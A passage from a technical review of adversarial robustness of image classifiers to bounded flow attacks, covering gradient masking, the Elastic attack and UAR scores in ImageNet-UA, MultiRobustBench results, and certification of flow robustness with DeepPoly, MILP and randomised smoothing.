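The other rows barely change with more steps, but they are also suspicious. A classifier trained on noise of up to 2 should do poorly against noise of 8, yet here it does better than those trained on noise of 4 or 6. With a flow limit of 0.1 pixels in training, it kept 67.5% accuracy after 100 steps. Zhang and Wang suggest that smaller training limits may be beneficial. A more likely explanation is gradient masking, where a classifier's gradients fail to lead the attacker to images that would fool it, even though such images exist.

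Croce and Hein (2020) give good reason to suspect this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They tested each classifier with AutoAttack, a combination of four different attacks, and counted an image as robust only if all four failed. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier they tested at this noise limit had a robust accuracy of 59.5%, well below 67.5%.

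They did not test the joint classifier, but they did test closely related defences by the same two researchers. One is Bilateral, the method behind the "Noise, one-step" row above. Another, Feature Scattering, is a separate defence against noise. The table compares them with the multi-step noise training of Mądry and colleagues:

| Defence | Originally reported | 100-step PGD variant | AutoAttack |
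|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral | 58.6% | 59.1% | 29.4% |
| Feature Scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 36.6% |

Both newer defences had seemed much stronger than the older one but turned out to be weaker. A second Bilateral classifier fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. The middle column gives results for a PGD attack with an automatic step size that maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It revealed none of these weaknesses, so the 52.7% from Zhang and Wang's longer attack may still be far too high.

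Much of the improvement came from changing the loss. Croce and Hein divide the gap between the correct score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect the attack. They also target nine wrong labels in turn, which gives the attacker more chances to find a useful gradient direction. A targeted version of this attack brought Bilateral down to 33.6% by itself.

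Label smoothing is a plausible cause of the masking. As a deliberate demonstration, *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combines one-step training, a larger random start and label smoothing, which is nearly how the one-step classifiers above were trained. The classifier looked robust to PGD and kept high accuracy on unaltered images, but its gradients were masked. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that smoothing gives no real or stable robustness, and that attacks with larger steps, more restarts and starting points further from the image can remove most of the apparent gain.

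Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) attributes them to the margin loss. If one of the two scores in that loss has a much larger gradient than the other, the attacker mostly changes that score and may never close the gap between them. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* calls this explanation too absolute but doesn't offer a complete one of its own.

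Zhang and Wang checked for masking by attacking the joint classifier with images made for other networks. Its accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher, so these images were weaker than direct attacks, as expected if the gradients are informative. This rules out only severe masking. Bilateral, for example, also resisted AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, keeping 64.2% accuracy.

AutoAttack covers only noise, so it doesn't directly test the flow figures. The flow attack's fixed step of 0.15 pixels, half the limit, may be a weakness, since Croce and Hein identify fixed step sizes as one reason PGD overestimates robustness. The row for the multi-step noise-trained classifier is probably the most reliable in the main table, because AutoAttack lowered that method's reported accuracy by only three points. The row for the multi-step joint classifier is less certain because its training includes label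 smoothing.

### Separate or overlapping?

Jordan and colleagues call noise and flow "orthogonal". Zhang and Wang argue that robustness to noise and robustness to flow partly overlap, since both attacks change pixel values. They are responding to Engstrom and colleagues, who studied rotations and shifts of the whole image. They don't discuss Jordan and colleagues.

Some of the disagreement comes from attacks that move the whole image. *Toward Adversarial Robustness via Semi-supervised Robust Training* (2020) finds that noise training has almost no benefit against spatial attacks on CIFAR-10, including one that keeps the worst of several transformations. Jordan and colleagues' noise-trained network was also only about three points better than their undefended one under rotation and shift. Zhang and Wang's results don't contradict these findings, because a 0.3-pixel limit allows hardly any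 movement of this kind.

For flows that vary from pixel to pixel, the two papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, noise training gives more than half as much protection against flow as flow training does. Zhang and Wang found even more overlap on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where noise training raised accuracy under flow from 7.3% to 76.7% and one-step joint training reached only 79.1%.

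Results conflict on whether flow training protects against noise. Zhang and Wang's flow-trained classifier kept 18.7% accuracy under noise, while Jordan and colleagues' kept 0.36%. Laidlaw and colleagues also found little protection. Their stAdv-trained classifiers kept 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% on 100 classes of ImageNet.

The 0.3-pixel limit partly explains this. Where brightness changes by about 27 per pixel, a flow within this limit can change a pixel's value by about 8, as much as noise with a budget of 8 could. Training on such flows resembles noise training restricted to edges and texture, so it should give some protection against noise, but less than noise training gives against flow. The results fit this pattern. The comparison with noise no longer holds at 1.6 pixels.

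A larger limit can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.6-pixel square contains the 0.3-pixel disc, and a classifier that resisted the larger flows would also resist the smaller ones. Jordan and colleagues' smoothness penalty probably matters too, since Zhang and Wang let each pixel move independently. Independent moves can brighten one edge pixel and darken the next, much as noise does, and a smooth flow can't do this as freely. Jordan and colleagues' flow-trained classifier may therefore have seen few images that looked noisy.

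The training recipes also differ. Zhang and Wang used a larger network and trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) when training involved flow, compared with 100 for multi-step noise training. Their noise attack ran for 20 steps, Jordan and colleagues' ran for at least 100, and Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack. A stronger attack might well lower the 18.7%. Separating these causes would require training the same network at both limits, with and without the penalty, and testing every version with the same strong attacks.

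The shape of the noise limit may also affect the overlap. On ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues' classifier trained on noise with an ℓ∞ limit kept 4.6% accuracy under stAdv, compared with 22.8% for one trained with a Euclidean limit. A Euclidean limit caps the total size of the change, so an attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels, as a flow attacker does at edges. On CIFAR-10, however, the Euclidean classifier's advantage was only three points (7.8% to 4.8%).

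On present evidence, training on noise partly protects classifiers against small, ragged flows. The evidence that training on flows protects against noise is much weaker, because it comes mainly from Zhang and Wang's 20-step attacks.

### Warping the labels too

*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) extends training on bounded flow from classifiers to SAM2, a segmentation model that marks which pixels belong to an object the user has clicked on. SAM2 gives one confidence score for the whole mask, so users can't tell which parts of an outline to doubt. Zhou and colleagues add an uncertainty estimate for every pixel and train it on images with altered colours and shapes.

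A small deformation network takes the image and the object's mask and predicts a flow field, with an ℓ∞ limit on the offsets and no PGD loop. It trains in the same backward pass as the segmentation model, but the program reverses the sign of its gradient, so it learns to raise the loss that the segmentation model is lowering. The program also subtracts the average offset from the field, which removes any shift of the whole image. The ℓ∞ limit is 0.15, with no unit given. If that is in PyTorch's coordinates, it allows moves of up to 7.5% of the image width.

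After warping the image, Zhou and colleagues warp the correct mask with the same flow field. A classifier doesn't need this step because it has one label for the whole image, and a slightly warped photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog". In segmentation, every pixel has its own label, so if a pixel just inside the dog's outline now takes its value from the grass outside, its correct label changes from "dog" to "background". If the mask weren't warped too, training would penalize the model for following the new outline, and the deformation network could raise the loss just by moving the object.

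Reading each pixel's value and label from the same position keeps them matched. Bilinear interpolation gives some boundary pixels a label between 0 and 1, which is reasonable for a pixel that now mixes dog and grass. Additive noise doesn't require resampling the labels because it leaves every object where it was.

In classification, the flow limit helps ensure that the original label is still correct, since a large enough deformation could turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. In segmentation, the flow deforms the label along with the image, so the limit mainly keeps the training images realistic.

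Zhou and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on 23 others. Their full method raised the model's average segmentation score from 79.9 without altered images to 81.6. It also raised a measure of how well uncertainty matches error from 55.4 to 63.7, where about 50 is chance. Deformation alone scored 80.4 on segmentation, below the 80.8 from adding random noise, so the gain seems to depend on combining deformation with the colour changes. These tests measure how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of images. Zhou and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who chooses the flow.

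## The Elastic attack in ImageNet-UA: smoothed fields on larger images

Most of the training results so far come from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. ImageNet-UA is a benchmark that tests classifiers on photographs 224 pixels wide, using attacks they were not trained against. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues introduced it in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) and revised it heavily in 2023. One of its attacks, Elastic, is a flow attack with an ℓ∞ limit and a blur that keeps the flow smooth. Kang, Sun and colleagues had described Elastic in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), a few months before the benchmark paper.

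### Blurring the flow field

The attacker optimises a raw field *W*, none of whose components may exceed ε in size. A Gaussian filter then replaces each raw vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the 25×25 block around it. The weights fall off with distance, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The blurred field *V* warps the image:

$$V_p = \sum_q k_q\, W_{p+q}, \qquad k_q \ge 0, \qquad \sum_q k_q = 1$$

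Averaging can't make the field exceed the limit, because if no raw component is larger than ε, no component of *V* is larger than the sum of k_q ε, which is ε. So the attacker only has to clip the raw field. The blur leaves a uniform field unchanged, so the attacker can still shift the whole image by the full ε.

The blur prevents the attacker from moving pixels independently. The weight at the centre of the filter is about 0.018, so a raw vector of 1 pixel surrounded by zeros moves its own pixel by less than 0.02 pixels. Raw vectors that alternate between left and right cancel almost completely. The sharpest change the attacker can make is to switch the raw field from −ε to +ε across a line. Neighbouring vectors on either side of the line differ by 2ε before the blur but by only 0.27ε after it.

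Elastic therefore has a built-in smoothness limit γ of about 0.27ε on each component, whereas stAdv's penalty only discourages uneven flows. The reading positions of two horizontal neighbours can swap order only if ε is above roughly 3.8 pixels. Below that, the attacker can't scramble fine detail the way that makes unsmoothed flows look broken.

The blur also affects which flows are worth using. For a small flow, the loss changes by the sum of h_i · V_i, where h_i combines local contrast with the classifier's sensitivity at pixel *i*. The filter is symmetric, so away from the image border it makes no difference whether it blurs the flow or the gradient:

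$$\sum_i h_i \cdot V_i = \sum_j \bar h_j \cdot W_j \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_j \|\bar h_j\|_1$$

Here h̄ is the gradient field after the same blur. Where neighbouring gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel and the attacker gains little. Elastic therefore works best where moving a whole stretch of outline in the same direction helps the attack, and it gains much less from the local rearrangement of pixels that Sun and colleagues saw in stAdv's images.

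Every Elastic flow satisfies the plain ℓ∞ limit with the same ε, but most flows within the plain limit are not smooth enough for Elastic to produce. A classifier can therefore be much more accurate under Elastic than under the strongest flow within that limit.

Kang and colleagues found Elastic harder to optimise than their other attacks. They gave it 30 PGD steps during training and 100 during testing, compared with 10 and 50 for the others, but were not confident that this was enough. A later check found little difference between 50 and 200 steps, so running the same search for longer probably wouldn't help, though a different search might. The attack also targets a randomly chosen wrong label, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under an untargeted attack.

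### Six attack sizes and one score

The original benchmark summarises a classifier's resistance to an attack in a score called UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness). It compares the classifier's accuracy at six attack sizes with the accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieves at the same sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(\varepsilon_k)}$$

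ATA stands for adversarial training accuracy. A score near 100 means that a classifier does about as well as one whose trainers knew the attack in advance, according to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019). For Elastic, the benchmark uses these reference values, which come from ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Limit ε on the raw field (pixels) | Accuracy after adversarial training |
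|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 83.2% |
| 2 | 78.1% |
| 4 | 75.6% |
| 8 | 57.0% |
| 16 | 22.5% |

The reference accuracies add up to 402.3. An undefended ResNet-50 has a UAR of 24.9 against Elastic, so its six accuracies must add up to about 100, an average of 16.7%. The ResNet-50 trained on Elastic flows of up to 8 pixels has a UAR of 91, which corresponds to an average accuracy of 61%.

Because UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, the small sizes count for more. A classifier that matched the reference at 0.25 and 0.5 pixels but got nothing right at the other four sizes would score 42. One that matched it at every size except 16 pixels, where it got nothing right, would score 94. Two classifiers with the same UAR may therefore fail at very different displacements.

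The effect of a given size also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, Elastic training achieved 58.2% at 1 pixel and 45.4% at 2 pixels, while on the larger ImageNet-UA photographs it achieved 78.1% at 2 pixels. Image size is probably part of the reason, since 2 pixels is 6% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image and less than 1% of the width of an ImageNet-UA photograph, but the networks and the number of classes also differ.

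### Noise training looks better at small sizes

A ResNet-50 trained on noise with a Euclidean (ℓ2) limit seemed to resist Elastic well at small sizes but failed at large ones. If a researcher had tested only one size, their conclusion about whether noise training protects against flow would have depended on which size they chose.

The earlier analysis of local contrast suggests why. Flows of a fraction of a pixel change edges much as noise does, but a flow of 8 pixels can replace whole strips of the image with pixel values from other objects.

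Training on noise did help on average. It raised the mean UAR over attacks that the classifier had not met from 14.0 to 50.7, and Elastic was among the attacks against which the score rose substantially. In the other direction, UAR scores for classifiers that trained on Elastic, or on Elastic and ℓ∞ noise together, were as follows:

| Training | UAR against Elastic | UAR against ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|---|
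| Undefended | 24.9 | 2.7 |
| Elastic, up to 2 pixels | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic, up to 4 pixels | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic, up to 8 pixels | 91 | 31 |
| Elastic up to 2 pixels and noise up to 4 | 63 | 68 |
| Elastic up to 4 pixels and noise up to 8 | 65 | 35 |
| Elastic up to 8 pixels and noise up to 16 | 43 | 69 |

It is hard to tell from a noise score of 37 whether flow training gives a real benefit, because of how the score weights the six noise limits (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32). A classifier that matched the reference at 1 and 2 and failed at every larger limit would score 46. The Elastic-trained classifiers may therefore have almost no resistance to noise of 8, which would agree with the near-zero accuracies that Jordan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

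Joint training applies both attacks to each image and trains the classifier on whichever result has the higher loss. None of the joint classifiers matched the best Elastic score, and the researchers judged the method a failure. But the classifier trained with the smallest limits scored only 5 points lower against Elastic than one trained on 2-pixel flows alone, and 31 points higher against noise. The noise score of 35 in the next row is hard to explain, because the neighbouring scores are both close to 70. It may come from a training run that went wrong.

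Kang and colleagues found that testing an attack at a single size can also miss harm. Training on Elastic flows of 4 pixels or more generally raised accuracy against Elastic at those sizes but lowered it against every other attack they tried. They criticise earlier studies, including that of Jordan and colleagues, for using a single size per attack on small images. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges of sizes, Elastic appeared stronger relative to the other attacks than it did in their full results.

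Their remedy is to choose the range separately for each attack. At the smallest size, adversarial training should barely reduce accuracy. At the largest, the attack should either defeat adversarial training or confuse people. OpenAI recommends stopping at the largest size where people can still recognise the image, and testing that size against well-defended classifiers, because an attack uses its full budget only when the classifier is hard to fool.

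### MultiRobustBench and the difficulty of flow

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine kinds of attack, including Elastic and stAdv, at 20 strengths each. None of the classifiers had been trained on Elastic or stAdv, though most had been trained on noise and some on attacks within an LPIPS limit.

Their main score, the competitiveness ratio, resembles UAR but divides before averaging. At each strength, it expresses the classifier's accuracy as a percentage of that of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. It then averages these percentages, so every strength has equal weight. With the six Elastic sizes above, a classifier that matched the reference only at 0.25 and 0.5 pixels would score 33 instead of the 42 it would get under UAR.

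Flow attacks were generally the hardest to defend against. The best score against Elastic was 38.48, from a classifier trained on ℓ∞ noise using synthetic images. The best against stAdv was 50.35, from the LPIPS-trained classifier of Laidlaw and colleagues. Neither classifier was among the top three overall. These scores are percentages of another network's accuracy, so 50.35 doesn't mean the classifier got half the images right.

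The Elastic limits in this test go up to about 1 and the stAdv limits up to 0.1, both without a stated unit. The Elastic limits are presumably in pixels, as in the original attack. If the stAdv coordinates run from −1 to 1, 0.1 is 1.6 pixels, the limit Jordan and colleagues used. Dai and colleagues also reduce the weight on stAdv's smoothness penalty as the limit ε grows, setting it to 0.0025/ε. Doubling a flow doubles its penalty, so scaling a flow and its limit together leaves the weighted penalty unchanged. The stAdv search has only 20 steps, few compared with the attacks described earlier. The reference networks were attacked with the same short search, so the ratios may be more reliable than the accuracies used to calculate them.

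Some standard ways to improve robustness did little against flow attacks. When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to LPIPS training, the average score over all attacks rose, but the worst-case scores against Elastic did not improve and those against stAdv fell significantly. Longer training raised the worst-case scores against most attacks but lowered them against Elastic. They then added Elastic to the training, with ε = 0.7, and saw little change. They trained on the higher of the two losses, so the LPIPS attack may usually have produced the higher loss, and the classifier may seldom have learned from an Elastic image.

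The best of the 16 classifiers had a ratio of 3.30% under its worst attack. The reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, so that classifier got at most 3.3% of images right, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Dai and colleagues left out ImageNet because running so many attacks on large images would take too much computation.

### Elastic accuracies in the 2023 revision

The October 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA gives accuracies on ImageNet for newer and larger networks and all 1,000 classes. It replaces UAR with a simpler score, the average accuracy over eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high sizes for each attack but base their main comparisons on the medium one. This makes the results easier to read but removes the original score's protection against misleading budgets.

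At the medium size, they found these accuracies under Elastic. The noise column uses PGD with a limit of 4:

| Network and training | Unaltered | Noise | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ noise of 8 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-50, Euclidean noise | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 17.9% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ noise of 4 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 26.3% |
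| Swin-base | 85.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.0% | 42.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% |

Noise training nearly triples the ResNet-50's accuracy under Elastic, but CutMix, which trains on images patched together from two photographs, does better without training on any attacked images. The large modern networks do better still. ConvNeXt-V2-huge gets no images right under noise and 42.5% right under Elastic, so a network can resist smooth flows on photographs without resisting noise. This fits what Petrini and colleagues found, that modern networks become stable under ordinary smooth deformations as they learn to classify.

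Euclidean noise training has a higher average accuracy than ℓ∞ noise training over the eight attacks (13.9% to 10.0%), and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it as a baseline. The whole advantage comes from an attack on JPEG-compressed images. The two methods are tied under Elastic, so robustness to flow is no reason to prefer Euclidean training.

DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a very large image collection, may be less robust than it appears. Its accuracy under noise fell from 15.3% to zero when Kaufmann and colleagues used two attacks from AutoAttack. They didn't report an equally strong test for Elastic, so DINOv2's 42.6% under that attack could also be too high. The ConvNeXt result is less suspicious, because ordinary PGD already found noise that fooled that network on every image.

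The Elastic budget is hard to convert to pixels because Kaufmann and colleagues list the medium size, 0.25, as a Euclidean limit without a unit. If it capped the whole field in pixels, the typical displacement would be about 0.001 pixels. If it capped each raw vector in pixels, a random field would move pixels by about 0.01 pixels after the 2019 blur. Yet random Elastic fields, without optimisation, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 62.8%. The unit is therefore probably larger than a pixel, perhaps a coordinate that runs from −1 to 1, and 42.6% should not be read as accuracy at a quarter of a pixel.

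Human raters chose the right label for 92.0% of Elastic images and 95.4% of unaltered ones. The raters didn't compare the images with the originals, so these results don't show that the distortion was hard to see.

These are the most recent accuracies in ImageNet-UA, and they cover networks only up to 2023, not the large multimodal models of 2026. Accuracy rises with network size, but the trend is too uncertain to extrapolate to those models, because Kaufmann and colleagues found diminishing returns within the ConvNeXt-V2 family.

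### Defences that keep learning

Both benchmarks test fixed classifiers. A company could instead retrain its classifier whenever a new attack appears, but retraining may undo protection against earlier attacks, as training on large Elastic flows did in experiments by Kang and colleagues.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes a 2025 method for this problem, continual robust training, which adapts the classifier to new attacks while regularising its raw scores. Across more than 100 combinations of attacks, it helped classifiers stay resistant to earlier attacks. It offers no guarantee against kinds of attack missing from the training, so a classifier trained only against noise could still be vulnerable to the first flow attack.

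Talluri ranks robustness to the worst of several attacks as the most important open problem in this area. In tests on leading CIFAR-10 defences, the gap between average and worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points. That figure pools different kinds of attack, so it doesn't isolate the effect of flow.

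## Proving that no bounded flow changes the prediction

When an attack fails, the classifier may withstand every flow within the limit, or the search may have missed one that changes the prediction. Accuracy under attack isn't enough to distinguish these cases, as the Bilateral defence's collapse under a better search showed.

A certificate is a proof, for a single input image, that no image in the threat model changes the classifier's prediction. Ruoss and colleagues produced the first certificates for flows that vary from pixel to pixel, and one of their examples shows why a failed attack does not prove robustness. They attacked an MNIST digit with flows of up to 0.3 pixels and could not change the prediction. But an exact verifier, which certifies an image whenever no harmful flow exists, could not certify this one. They conclude that a harmful flow must exist and that the attack missed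 it. This assumes that the verifier did not time out, which is likely because it averaged under two seconds per image on that network.

### The range of values each pixel can take

Infinitely many flows fall within a limit ε, so nobody can test them all. Ruoss and colleagues instead compute the lowest and highest value each output pixel can take, then try to prove that every image within those ranges gets the same label.

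Grid lines through the pixel centres cut the square of allowed reading positions into rectangles. Within one rectangle, the same four pixels supply the average. For the patch used in the first section (40, with 200 to its right, 60 below and 120 diagonally opposite), the interpolated value is

$$x' = 40 + 160a + 20b - 100ab$$

where *a* and *b* again measure the move to the right and down. With *b* fixed, the value changes at a constant rate as *a* changes, so its extremes lie on the left or right side of the rectangle. Along that side only *b* changes, again at a constant rate, which leads to a corner. The smallest and largest values in each rectangle are therefore always at corners.

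If ε = 0.5, the corners of this rectangle have the values 40, 120, 50 and 105, so a move to the right and down can produce any value from 40 to 120. Repeating this for the other three quarters of the square gives the pixel's full range. The calculation needs nine points when ε is at most 1, and 25 points when ε is 1.6. Unlike the contrast lemmas of Jordan and colleagues, it is exact and works at any ε.

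### Why greyscale flow is noise in disguise

Interpolation is continuous, so a reading position that moves from the lowest value to the highest passes through every value in between. Without a smoothness limit, each pixel can also move independently of its neighbours. For a greyscale image, an attacker with a flow limit can therefore produce exactly the images whose pixels all lie within their ranges.

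The per-pixel noise budget described earlier was an approximation for small flows. With the exact range of values for each pixel, bounded flow on a greyscale image is equivalent to additive noise at any ε. A verifier built for additive noise can handle bounded flow if it accepts different lower and upper limits at each pixel.

An attacker could also use the equivalence by running PGD directly on the pixel values, clipping each one to its range, and then finding a reading position that produces each final value. This would avoid the kinks in the sampler and would probably be a stronger test on greyscale images than running PGD on the flow field.

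The equivalence fails for colour images because one displacement moves all three channels together. Separate ranges for each channel would let a black pixel beside a white one turn red, which no flow can do. Ruoss and colleagues use these ranges anyway. Their certificates remain valid because the ranges contain every image a flow can produce. But the ranges also contain many images that no flow can produce, so the verifier may fail to certify a colour image that is safe.

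To estimate how much this matters, they sampled 10,000 random flows with ε = 1 and compared the ranges of the resulting pixel values with the calculated ranges. The samples covered 98.84% of the calculated ranges on CIFAR-10 and 98.76% on ImageNet, which they take as a sign that the bounds are reasonably tight. The figure for MNIST, where the calculated ranges are exact, was 99.10%, so the small shortfall comes mostly from having too few samples. But the test compares the ranges one channel at a time, so it can't detect the problem. The true volume of the set of reachable colour images, which they call infeasible to compute, is zero, because a pixel with two coordinates to vary can only trace out a surface in three-dimensional colour space. It remains unknown how many safe colour images the verifier rejects for this reason.

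### A proof on two pixels

The ranges also cover ragged flows. Ruoss and colleagues exclude these with a smoothness limit γ, the most by which the horizontal or vertical offsets of adjacent pixels may differ. The limit is difficult to use because it restricts displacements, whereas a verifier works with pixel values.

They explain their solution on a toy network with two adjacent input pixels, $x_0 = 0$ and $x_1 = 0.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The limits are ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, with the inputs in the middle, reproduces their numbers. Moving half a pixel either way gives $x_0$ a range of 0 to 0.25 and $x_1$ a range of 0.25 to 0.75. The network computes

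$$x_2 = 2x_0 - x_1 + 0.25, \qquad x_3 = x_1 - x_0 + 0.125$$

and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU, to get $x_4$ and $x_5$. The wrong label's score is $-2x_4$ and the right label's score is $-x_4 + x_5$.

The crudest method passes the ranges through the network one operation at a time. It bounds the wrong class's score between −1 and 0 and the right class's score between −0.375 and 0.875. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. The method does not account for both scores depending on the same $x_4$, so it allows $x_4$ to be 0 in one score and 0.5 in the other.

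DeepPoly, an existing verifier, avoids this by storing linear relations between neurons. It subtracts the scores first, so the right label leads by $x_4 + x_5$. Since $x_4$ is never negative and $x_5$ is at least $x_3$, the lead is at least $x_1 - x_0 + 0.125$. The minimum of this bound over the ranges of $x_0$ and $x_1$ is 0.125, so no allowed flow changes the label.

The second version of the network has −0.125 in place of +0.125 in $x_3$. The same argument now gives a lead of at least −0.125, which proves nothing. That worst case needs $x_0$ to read half a pixel to the right while $x_1$ reads half a pixel to the left, a difference of a whole pixel between neighbours. The smoothness limit forbids this. To tell the verifier so, Ruoss and colleagues bound each pixel value by a linear function of its displacement. If *v* and *w* are the horizontal offsets of the two pixels, then

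$$x_0 \le 0.125 + 0.25v, \qquad x_1 \ge 0.5 + 0.5w$$

Substituting these gives a lead of at least

$$0.25 + 0.5w - 0.25v = 0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25(w-v)$$

Without the smoothness limit, the minimum lead is still −0.125, at *w* = −0.5 and *v* = 0.5. With the limit, *w* − *v* can't fall below −0.25, so the lead is at least 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625 and the proof succeeds. In a real network, a linear program does this substitution for all pixels together.

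The example also shows that a failed proof doesn't mean a network is vulnerable. The second network was never vulnerable to flows of half a pixel, smooth or not. DeepPoly needed the smoothness limit to prove the network safe because it used only the fact that $x_4$ is at least 0. But $x_4$ is also at least $x_2$, so even without that limit the lead is at least $x_2 + x_3 = x_0 + 0.125$, which is never below 0.125.

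### Certification rates

The same thing happens on real networks. Ruoss and colleagues tried to certify 100 random test images from each dataset with two verifiers. DeepPoly is fast but approximate. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents a ReLU network exactly but takes longer, and they stopped it after five minutes. These are the results for a small MNIST network trained on flow attacks of up to 0.5 pixels, with DeepPoly's rate before MILP's:

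| Smoothness limit γ | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% / 97% | 6% / 89% | 0% / 76% |
| 0.1 | 78% / 98% | 40% / 91% | 7% / 85% |
| 0.01 | 91% / 99% | 75% / 98% | 32% / 88% |
| 0.001 | 92% / 98% | 77% / 99% | 35% / 89% |

At ε = 0.4, a smoothness limit of γ = 0.001 raises DeepPoly's certification rate from 6% to 77%. MILP certifies 89% of images at that ε with no smoothness limit, so most of the images that DeepPoly couldn't certify were safe even without one. k-ReLU, a verifier of intermediate precision, certified 24% without a smoothness limit and 51% with γ = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, MILP's rate falls from 99% to 98% as the smoothness limit tightens. This is probably due to the five-minute cut-off, since a tighter limit only rules out flows and can't make an image less safe.

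A limit of 0.001 also allows very little besides shifting the whole image. On a 28×28 image, opposite corners are 54 steps apart, so their horizontal offsets can differ by at most 0.054 pixels. The 77% rate therefore applies to almost rigid shifts of up to 0.4 pixels in each direction. A limit of 0.1 is more interesting because it allows real bending and is close to the smoothness that Elastic's blur enforces at this size. At that limit, DeepPoly certifies 40% and MILP certifies 91%.

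Training affects how well the approximate verifier, DeepPoly, works. DiffAI is a training method that makes networks easier to certify, and Ruoss and colleagues tested MNIST networks trained this way with pixel noise of up to about 77 but no flow attacks. At ε = 0.4 with no smoothness limit, DeepPoly certified 74% of images on the small DiffAI network, almost as many as the 76% certified by MILP, the exact verifier. However, MILP certified fewer images than it did on the flow-trained network. At ε = 0.3 the rates were 90% for DeepPoly and 91% for MILP. A flow of that size changes a pixel on a straight black-and-white edge by at most 76.5, just within the noise limit used in training. At ε = 0.5 it can change the pixel by 127.5, and the rates drop to 40% and 50%.

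The CIFAR-10 certification rates are higher than the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified. On a small DiffAI network at ε = 0.4, MILP's rate rose from 38% without a smoothness limit to 69% at γ = 0.001. But this network classifies only 42.6% of test images correctly, so the rates must either leave out misclassified images or count wrong predictions that stay the same. The difference is largest for the biggest network, a ResNet with 108,000 neurons and 27.7% accuracy. MILP certified 87% at ε = 0.4 without a smoothness limit, which is about 24% of the test set if the rate covers only correctly classified images.

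### Other limits, running times and gaps

The corner argument depends on the square shape of the ℓ∞ limit. A limit on the sum of the horizontal and vertical moves is diamond-shaped, and the interpolated value follows a parabola along its slanted sides, so it can peak between the corners. For a disc, the extremes may lie on the arc, and finding them requires solving a fourth-degree equation. Ruoss and colleagues use root-finding here because an ordinary search might stop short of the true extreme, and a range even slightly too narrow would invalidate the proof.

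The diamond fits inside a disc of the same radius, so it is even easier to certify. On the small DiffAI network for MNIST, MILP certified 79% of images for a diamond of radius 0.5, five points more than for the disc. At radius 0.9, the rates were 21% for the diamond, 13% for the disc and 5% for the square. No method certified many images at limits approaching one pixel, and Jordan and colleagues allow their attacker 1.6 pixels.

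Computing the pixel ranges takes at most 0.02 seconds per image, even on ImageNet. Nearly all the time is spent on the network and the smoothness limit. On the flow-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.4, DeepPoly took 0.8 seconds per image without a smoothness limit and 9 to 12 seconds with one. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, adding γ = 0.1 raised DeepPoly's time from 77 to 394 seconds and MILP's from 446 to 1,168. The gains of four and two percentage points, respectively, seem small for the extra time.

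Ruoss and colleagues do not certify any ImageNet classifier. They attribute this to the networks rather than the image size, because ordinary ImageNet networks aren't provably robust and adversarially trained ones are too inaccurate. But computing the linear bounds needed for the smoothness limit took 236 seconds per ImageNet image, before any verification. The method also doesn't cover ordinary rotations or flows that sample from outside the image.

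### Randomising the reading positions

A different kind of certificate does scale to large networks, but it is not certain to hold. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with the average of its outputs over many randomly altered copies of the input. A small change to the input changes this average only slightly, whichever classifier is used. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to flow by adding random numbers to the reading positions instead of the pixel values.

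Let $p_A$ be the average score of the leading label over the random flows, and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier keeps its label under any additional flow *f* that satisfies

$$\|f\|_2 \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

if the random offsets come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or

$$\|f\|_1 \le \lambda\,(p_A - p_B)$$

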